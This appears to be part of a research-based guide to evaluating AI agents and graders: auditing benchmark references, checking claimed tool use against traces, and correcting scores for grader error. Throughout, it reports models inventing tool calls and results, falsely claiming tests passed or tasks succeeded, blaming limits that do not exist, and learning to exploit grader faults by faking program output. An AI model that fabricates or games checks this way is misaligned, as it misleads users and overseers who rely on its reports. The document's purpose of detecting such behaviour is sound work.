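The reference analysis may contain choices that the question doesn't mention. BixBench, an earlier set of 205 bioinformatics questions, uses model graders, exact matching and numerical ranges. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts reviewed 50 of its questions and revised the wording or answer of 17. In one case, the question asked for a comparison of patients with controls, but the reference program also adjusted for sex. An agent that followed the question literally could get a different answer and fail.

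Tu and colleagues had five models compare each question with its reference program and grading rules. Together, the models identified 20 of the 24 separate problems behind the experts' revisions, while the best single model identified 13. All five also flagged a reference program that dropped two samples without explanation, which the experts had not flagged. The audit cost less than $15. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, the same method found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including instructions that named the wrong data file.

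Many of the models' other warnings did not match a known problem, so an expert still has to check them. When a question depends on an unstated choice, evaluators can fix it the same way they would fix an unfair coding test, by stating the choice in the question or by accepting other defensible results.

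## Checking whether reported tool use took place

An assistant finishes a coding task and writes, "I ran the code and all tests passed." Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell whether any test ran. A report of tool use can go wrong in four ways:

- The assistant made no call, so no test ran.
- The call failed, for example because the test program crashed, but the assistant reported a success.
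- The tests ran and one of 42 failed, but the assistant misquoted the output as 42 passes.
- The assistant received a sound result and ignored it, for instance by declaring the code ready to release despite the failed test.

The evaluator needs the trace to see whether the assistant ran the tests. Checking the end state doesn't show this, though it may show that the code is broken.

### Matching statements with the trace

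The harness should record every call and return value somewhere the model can't write. The text of the conversation isn't enough to show that a tool ran, because a model can imitate a tool's output. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that earlier Claude models often wrote made-up tool calls and results, as if they had used a shell or database. A grader that reads the transcript as plain text could mistake these for real ones.

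*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the tools issue one signed receipt per call. Comparing the receipts with the response shows which calls the assistant invented and which it left out. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also distinguishes calls that the software rejected before running them from calls that ran and failed.

The record should include the arguments the tool actually received. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) altered some calls after the model had written them, for example by changing London to Manchester. An agent that then reported the returned temperature as London's had quoted the output accurately but given the weather for the wrong city.

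The evaluator lists each statement about an action or result, finds the call in the record that should support it, and compares the statement with the call's output. The call must come from the same run, because, as *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes, a valid citation and a valid log can belong to different runs or different versions of a source. The evaluator then reruns whatever can be rerun on a saved copy of the files and data, and marks the remaining statements "unverified".

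Suppose a user asks an assistant to fix a rounding bug in invoicing software, run its 42 tests and count the affected invoices. The trace contains five calls:

1. `edit_file("invoice.py")` → saved
2. `run_tests("all")` → 41 passed, 1 failed (`test_refund`)
3. `edit_file("invoice.py")` → saved
4. `run_tests("test_refund")` → 1 passed
5. `count_affected_invoices()` → error: database timed out

The assistant replies, "I corrected the rounding in `invoice.py`, and all 42 tests pass. The bug affected 318 invoices."

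| Statement | Evidence in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant edited the rounding code | Calls 1 and 3 saved changes to the file | Supported, once the evaluator has read the changes |
| All 42 tests pass | 41 passed before the last edit, and only `test_refund` ran after it | Unverified until someone reruns all 42 |
| The bug affected 318 invoices | The only count timed out | Invented |

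If all 42 tests pass in the rerun, the assistant's statement about them is true, although the assistant had not verified it. Even if a new count returned 318, the assistant would still have reported a result it never received.

An agent can also invent evidence in the end state. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that claims to have downloaded a file but has made up its contents. Checking only that the file exists would not catch this.

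Programs can do some of the matching. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a monitor that extracts the main values from an answer and flags the answer if none of them appears in any tool output. It also recalculates totals, averages and counts, so that it doesn't flag a correct total as invented. An early version relied only on a model's judgment of whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 flags, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 on correct ones.

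Matching numbers to tool outputs also needs care. Gurram tested a rule that blocked any answer containing a number absent from those outputs. Only 24% of the blocked answers were on tasks that the model got wrong without the rule, partly because the rule also applied to list numbering and parts of dates.

### Tests that expose false reports

Evaluators can also design tasks in which a false report is easy to recognize.

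| Change to the task | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Whether the model invents a call or a result | Whether it accurately reports results that it does receive |
| Make the tool fail | Whether the model admits the failure | How often users would meet a false report, which depends on how often real tools fail |
| Return a distinctive value, such as a stock count of 7,319 | Whether the output reached the answer | Whether the model interpreted the value correctly |

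The distinctive value must be hard to guess but still plausible. If the tool returned a stock count of −5, a model might reasonably refuse to report it as the stock level.

How often a model gives a false report after a tool fails depends a lot on how visible the failure is. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for fictional records, such as the balance of a made-up account, and forced the model to call a tool that always returned something unusable. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests for information that the tool was meant to provide. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false report on 14.1% of them. The rate was 0% when the tool's response had the status "error", but 45.3% when the status was "ok" and "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. A test that uses only clear error messages would miss this problem.

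Kaynar and colleagues ran agents on real files and databases and introduced nine kinds of fault. The agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% of 2,100 runs. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned partial data and 15.3% when the system denied permission.

Differences in tasks and models may explain why the 15.3% is higher than the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for clear errors. Kaynar and colleagues' agents could look for the answer elsewhere, and a workaround that produced a wrong value counted as fabrication. In Sethi and colleagues' study, Gemini had only one tool and no other source.

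### Honest errors and false reports

In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750, but the tool had returned only half of the rows. The researchers count this as fabrication, although the agent had correctly added up the rows it received. Their monitor lowered the fabrication rate for partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the wrong total in such cases matches the tool output.

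Instructing the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication after clear errors but not after partial data. This suggests that many agents hadn't noticed anything was missing. An evaluator who wants to measure honesty should therefore separate cases of unnoticed missing data from invented results. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly distinguishes accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs).

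In practice, graders can use the tool trace to distinguish errors from false reports. A wrong answer that follows from what the tools returned is an error, though the response can still be careless if the output showed signs of being incomplete. A statement is a false report if it contradicts the tool outputs or claims a result that none of them contained.

Sometimes the tool's own output is misleading. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages. The feature reported how many pages it had submitted, but the receiving service had rejected all of them. If an assistant repeated that number, its report would match the trace, so an evaluator would have to check with the receiving service to find the problem.

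A false explanation for a missing result is also a false report. If a balance lookup returns garbled text and the assistant replies that it is "not able to access account balances", the assistant has blamed a limit that doesn't exist. A grader needs the tool's description to know whether such a limit is real. Some of Sethi and colleagues' requests asked for information outside the tool's stated purpose, so an assistant that refused for that reason was telling the truth. In a sample, their model grader labeled ten such refusals as false, and a human annotator confirmed none of those labels.

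A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew that a report was false. Halstead and Westover found that OpenAI's o3-mini often reasoned openly about deceiving the user in response to certain difficult requests. But the absence of such signs doesn't prove that a false report was an honest mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the models the company has tested that are best at controlling the contents of their reasoning. A grader can mark a report false without deciding what the model intended.

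### Measured rates

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code, sometimes on a laptop of its own. In one conversation, it gave the user a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake.

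The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes related tests in which OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions that depended on them. The o3 model still answered 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 about 9%, according to Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026).

In 2026, OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" for a behavior it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A call in the trace therefore proves only that a tool ran, and the evaluator must still check whether the tool did the job the response describes.

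Anthropic's 2026 tests of its own models show a large improvement. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing results in 84.8% of tests with a missing tool, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

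The problem persists. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehavior from the previous six months of training and evaluation. Colliander (2026), in *Avslöjandet*, reports that they included invented figures and hidden mistakes.

Independent studies cover more companies' models, though mostly older ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Of the 1,730 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, 616 ended with a claim of success.

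| Study | Situation | Model | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | The tool is missing | Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% |
| Sethi and colleagues | The tool returns nothing usable | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The tool is faulty | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The tool is faulty | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% |
| Gurram | The model reports a result but received no tool output | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.5% |
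| Gurram | The model reports a result but received no tool output | GPT-4o | 0% (of 50 runs) |
| Advani | The task has failed | GPT-5.2 | 13% |
| Advani | The task has failed | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 79% |

These rates have different denominators. Advani's are shares of failed runs, and the 616 claims of success counted as false amount to only 6% of all runs. Some of those claims may have been true. In the airline and retail tasks, τ²-bench has failed agents that acted correctly because its references were wrong. If such an agent accurately reported a refund, its report would count as a false claim. This might partly explain why 45% to 47% of failures in those tasks ended in a claim of success, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks. Advani suggests another reason, that the telecom customer can check the agent's work.

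The harness can also cause false reports. In Gurram's study, a model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the harness would accept the answer without running the call. Full logs were available for 469 runs in which no tool call was run, and this happened in 462 of them. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made calls in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. The evaluator should therefore make the harness stop the model after each call and wait for the tool's output.

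### What raters can see

Raters who see only the final text may accept a plausible answer that the model made up. Gurram had three people judge 100 answers against short descriptions of the tasks. The raters agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but they accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. A program that compared the answers with the traces disagreed with the raters on 18 of the 85 answers it could check. The correct tool outputs supported the program's judgment in 16 of those cases and the raters' judgment in none. Close agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy when they all lack the same information.

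A model grader with access to the trace can still fail to detect false claims of success. Advani tested five models with several prompts and measured how well they separated false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing statements made the graders more likely to believe that the agent had finished, but removing those statements didn't raise any grader above 0.65. The graders were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

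A simple classifier trained on the words in the traces scored 0.83 on new tasks. It could help choose which traces a person should read, but a model could learn to avoid the phrases the classifier relies on.

Some products show users only the answer, or a brief label such as "searched the web", so the rater can't tell whether a call failed. Asking the assistant for the raw output doesn't help, because it may invent that too. Unless the rater can export the trace or repeat the work, the fair verdict is "unverified". Hetzscholdt notes that file uploads can fail without warning, and recommends that products report what the system actually read.

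Developers can also require the model to state whether retrieval worked. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, which reduced false reports from 14.1% to 0.87%. The tests all involved failed calls, so they don't show how often the model would write "FAILED" after receiving a good result. The status line is the model's own statement, so the evaluator should still check it against the trace.

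A trace may contain hundreds of calls, so an evaluator may ask another model to summarize it. The summary can omit a failed call or repeat the assistant's claim as if the trace confirmed it. To prevent this, a program should first extract every call with its status and return value, and attach all the errors to the summary. Each sentence of the summary should include the number of the call it describes so that the rater can open the original. The rater should also read a random sample of the calls that the summary leaves out.

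## Measuring the grader's errors and their effects

An evaluator tests a grader by comparing its verdicts with expert labels on the same responses. Suppose a grader has marked 1,000 responses from one model, accepting 700 and rejecting 300, so the model's reported score is 70%. The evaluator has the budget for about 300 expert labels.

### Testing a grader

The evaluator draws a random sample of 175 of the 700 accepted responses to find false acceptances, and 120 of the 300 rejected ones to find false rejections. The evaluator then mixes the samples, removes the verdicts and the model's name, and asks experts to mark each response right or wrong. Two experts should mark some of the same responses, because their disagreements show how reliable the labels are.

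Suppose the experts find 1 wrong response among the 175 accepted ones and 38 right responses among the 120 rejected ones. Each accepted response in the sample stands for 4 in the full set, and each rejected one stands for 2.5. Multiplying the sample counts by these weights gives an error table for all 1,000 responses.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response is right** | 696 | 95 | 791 |
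| **Response is wrong** | 4 | 205 | 209 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The false-acceptance rate is 4 of 209, or about 2%, and the false-rejection rate is 95 of 791, or about 12%. Without the scaling, the false-rejection rate would be 38 of 212, or 18%, because the evaluator sampled rejected responses more heavily than accepted ones.

The 95% interval for the false-rejection rate runs from about 9% to 15%. There was only one false acceptance, so the false-acceptance rate could be from almost zero to about 10%. An evaluator who worries most about false acceptances should have experts label more of the accepted responses. The model's true score on these 1,000 responses is less uncertain, at 79% plus or minus about 3 points.

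The grader and the experts agree on 901 of the 1,000 responses, but some of that agreement could arise by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A grader that accepted 70% of responses at random would agree with the experts on 61.6% of responses (0.70 × 0.791 + 0.30 × 0.209). Kappa is therefore (0.901 − 0.616) / (1 − 0.616), or about 0.74. For comparison, the GPT-4o labels that Huang and colleagues used to test rule-based graders reached a kappa of 0.93 against human labels.

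Kappa depends on the share of responses that are right. If the same grader, with the same error rates, marked a model that was right 95% of the time, kappa would fall to about 0.42. Youden's index, *J*, depends only on the two error rates. It equals 1 minus their sum, which is 0.86 here. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, and a grader whose verdicts carry no information has a *J* of 0.

The evaluator should also rerun the grader on the same saved responses and count the verdicts that change. Full reruns like those of LiveMCPBench mix the grader's variation with the agent's.

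A grader's error rates on one model's responses may not hold for another's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested model graders on responses from 15 models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong responses that a grader without an answer key caught fell from 68% to 17% as the responding models got stronger. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. The trend held with other grading prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter grader. The grader also rejected 49% of the right responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Evaluators therefore need fresh expert labels when they grade a new model or use a harder benchmark.

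### Correcting a score

Write *p* for the true share of right responses, *a* for the false-acceptance rate and *r* for the false-rejection rate. (The *a* in the earlier formula for choosing among samples meant something else.) The grader accepts a share 1 − *r* of the right responses and a share *a* of the wrong ones, so

observed score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

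With an observed score of 70%, *a* = 2% and *r* = 12%, *p* is 0.68/0.86, or 79%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. An evaluator who has labeled a sample of the 1,000 responses doesn't need the formula, because the error table already gives 79%. The formula is useful for later sets of responses that no expert has labeled.

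The raw score is too high when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *r*) and too low when *p* is above it. For this grader the threshold is 14%, so it understates the score of almost any useful model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with *a* = 30% and *r* = 10%, which overstates every score below 75%.

In a simulation of such a grader with 1,000 responses and 200 expert labels, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide, though. On real data about which of two chatbots people preferred, their widths ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points.

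Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide the expert labels between right and wrong responses. For the grader with *a* = 2% and *r* = 12%, about 170 of 200 labels should go to right responses, because most responses are right, which makes uncertainty about *r* matter more. The corrected score on 1,000 new responses would still have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Without a grader, experts would get about the same margin by marking 200 randomly chosen responses from the new set.

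The correction therefore saves work mainly when the grader is very accurate or when the evaluator can reuse the rates many times. None of the seven model graders that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough on the chatbot preferences to beat using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

When the observed rate is low, the correction can change it a lot. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On a labeled set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly classified 3 of 94 other pairs as similar (3.2%). With these error rates, an observed rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.2%. If the observed rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. To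 compute intervals, they resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, since pairs from the same paper are not independent. An evaluator with several responses to each task should likewise resample whole tasks.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A's true score is 80% and model B's is 75%. The grader never accepts a wrong response, but it rejects 15% of A's correct responses and 5% of B's, perhaps because A uses less common notation. A's observed score is then 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, and B's is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, so the weaker model appears to be ahead.

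Correcting both scores with the average false-rejection rate of 10% gives 76% for A and 79% for B, which is still the wrong order. A shared correction cannot change a ranking as long as *J* is positive, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides every result by *J*. Using each model's own error rates recovers 80% for A and 75% for B.

This also happens with real graders. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, *J* was similar for the two models in maths (0.64 and 0.67) but different in biology (0.18 and 0.53). In biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. In simulations, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting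 at all when the difference in *J* was large enough.

Fiedler's simulations favor a method called prediction-powered inference, which takes the experts' average on a labeled sample of each model's responses and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's score on the whole test and its score on the sample. Lee and colleagues object that such methods give biased results if the share of right responses in the labeled sample differs from that in the test. The two papers address different problems. Lee and colleagues assume that the grader's error rates stay the same while the share of right responses changes, and Fiedler studies error rates that differ between models. Drawing a random labeled sample from each model's own responses to the test avoids both problems but requires more labels.

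An evaluator who wants to share error rates should therefore first measure *J* separately for each model. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, sharing is unsafe. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, particularly with few labels or nearly tied models.

### Choosing the best of many samples

When right responses are rare, many of the responses a grader accepts can be wrong, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 5% of a model's responses to a hard problem are right, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong responses (*a*) and rejects 10% of right ones (*r*). Of 10,000 responses, 500 are right, and the grader accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Only 450 of the 925 accepted responses, or 49%, are right.

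By Iyengar's formula, a developer who submits a random accepted response will succeed about 30% of the time with 10 samples and 48% with 50. Taking more samples cannot raise this rate above 49%, even though 50 samples include at least one correct response 92% of the time.

Eliminating the false rejections would raise the limit only to 51%, while cutting the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. For this use, the evaluator should therefore spend most of the labeling budget on accepted responses to hard problems.

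Another option is to accept a response only if two graders both accept it. If both have the error rates above and their errors are independent, 94% of the responses they both accept are right. But model graders tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between the two graders' errors is 0.39, the share that are right falls to 68%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people on each pair. For *k* graders whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is

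*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With nine graders and *φ* = 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent graders of the same accuracy. Choosing models from different companies helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step made the correlation slightly stronger.

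These tasks involve ordinary language, where the majority view is not always a fact. Errors may be less correlated when graders compare a mathematical answer with a key. But the panel also had about two effective votes on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed labels for which of two responses is better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheaper grader had confidently given the wrong verdict. The median verdict of three stronger language models repeated the error in 82 of them. Some of the 82 may be labeling mistakes, since a wrong label would make every good grader look wrong. Experts should check such cases before anyone counts them as errors.

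A second check adds more information if it fails for different reasons than the first. For example, two models that read a program are more likely to miss the same errors than one model that reads it and a set of tests that run it.

### Random errors in training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each problem and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is right and are otherwise random. A right response then earns 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The model learns from the difference, which is 1 − *a* − *r*, or *J*.

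In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in a simplified mathematical model. If *J* is positive, training makes correct responses more common. If *J* is zero, the AI model drifts without improving, and if it is negative, training makes the AI model worse. Experiments with a small Qwen model on Python tasks matched the prediction that learning stops at *J* = 0.

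In the theory, random errors slow learning without changing the final result. Real training runs end before reaching that result, so the errors can still lower accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with a perfect grader. With *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, so that right answers to them earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72%, compared with 76% with no rewards reversed. *J* is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.2, when 40% of the rewards are reversed. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which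 makes *J* zero.

This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems. In the same study, the model reached 70% when it was rewarded for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, with no check on its answers, although its score later declined. Training may mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had.

Developers who know a grader's error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) measured two grading models on grade-school mathematics problems. One accepted 22% of wrong responses and rejected 32% of right ones, so its *J* was 0.46. Correcting for the measured rates improved a small Qwen model by more than 2 points with either grader. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested such corrections against errors that the model can learn to trigger.

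### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word. If that feature makes the grader accept wrong responses, the model can learn to produce it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two models with a perfect grader and with graders given deliberate faults. The table shows how often each trained model answered new sums correctly.

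| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word that fits sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
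| Accepts any response with a word that encourages bad working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two faults are the same kind of mistake but had different effects. The models mostly kept reasoning correctly with one trigger word and simply added it to their responses. With the other, they learned to imitate running a program and made up its output. Training rewarded this, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

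False rejections did less harm because the models could learn to avoid them. When the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting only answers that were slightly too high, or only those slightly too low, covers half as many wrong answers as accepting both. Yet the one-sided fault did more damage, especially to OLMo3-7B, probably because it pushed the model's answers in one direction. Measuring *J* before training would not reveal this difference either.

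Using the perfect grader on one training step in ten mostly fixed the milder faults. Preventing the collapse required using it on every other step, and the models usually kept producing the trigger.

A more accurate grader can also be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a model using a hybrid grader, which combined rules with a language model. The trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the grader used rules alone. They then trained the hybrid's language model specifically for grading, which improved both its precision and its recall on a fixed test set. But the model trained with this improved grader averaged only 55.6%, because it had learned to produce responses that the grader wrongly accepted. The researchers detected this by also grading the responses with GPT-4o, whose scores stopped rising while the rewards continued to rise.

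Some systematic errors are not exploitable. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests in MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2, and the model did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that pass them.

### How far the training results apply

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Most trained on mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found no training studies of long tasks with tools, so there is little evidence about how errors in tool-use graders affect training.

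Other models may tolerate reward errors less well. Llama-3.1-8B failed to learn when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though *J* was 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the answer keys with the models' own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models tolerate poor rewards mainly on tasks they are already good at.

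Some of the apparent tolerance for incorrect rewards may come from memorized test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remaining text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced clear gains, while random or wrong rewards produced little or no stable improvement.

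The contrast between random and exploitable errors is better supported than any single number. Egashira and colleagues found this contrast in two model families, with three training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But they designed the faults themselves for a simple arithmetic task, and real graders have several faults at once.

### What to publish about a grader

An evaluation should publish enough for readers to judge its verdicts and reproduce them:

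- **The grader itself.** Its name and version, the prompt or rules, the settings for extracting answers, and whether it saw a reference.
- **The error table.** Both error rates with intervals, the number of expert labels behind each, how the evaluator chose the sample, and how often the experts agreed with each other.
- **Differences between models.** Both rates for each model in the comparison, or at least for those with close scores.
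- **The raw and corrected scores.** The interval for the corrected score should include the uncertainty in the error rates.
- **Unstable and missing verdicts.** The share of verdicts that changed when the grader ran again, and the share of responses that received none.
- **The correlation of errors, for a panel.** The number of graders alone would overstate how much evidence their agreement provides.
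- **Errors during training, if the grader supplied rewards.** Both rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, with an independent score beside the training reward.
- **The responses, verdicts and expert labels.** Where privacy and the secrecy of the test allow it, these let others find errors that the evaluator missed.
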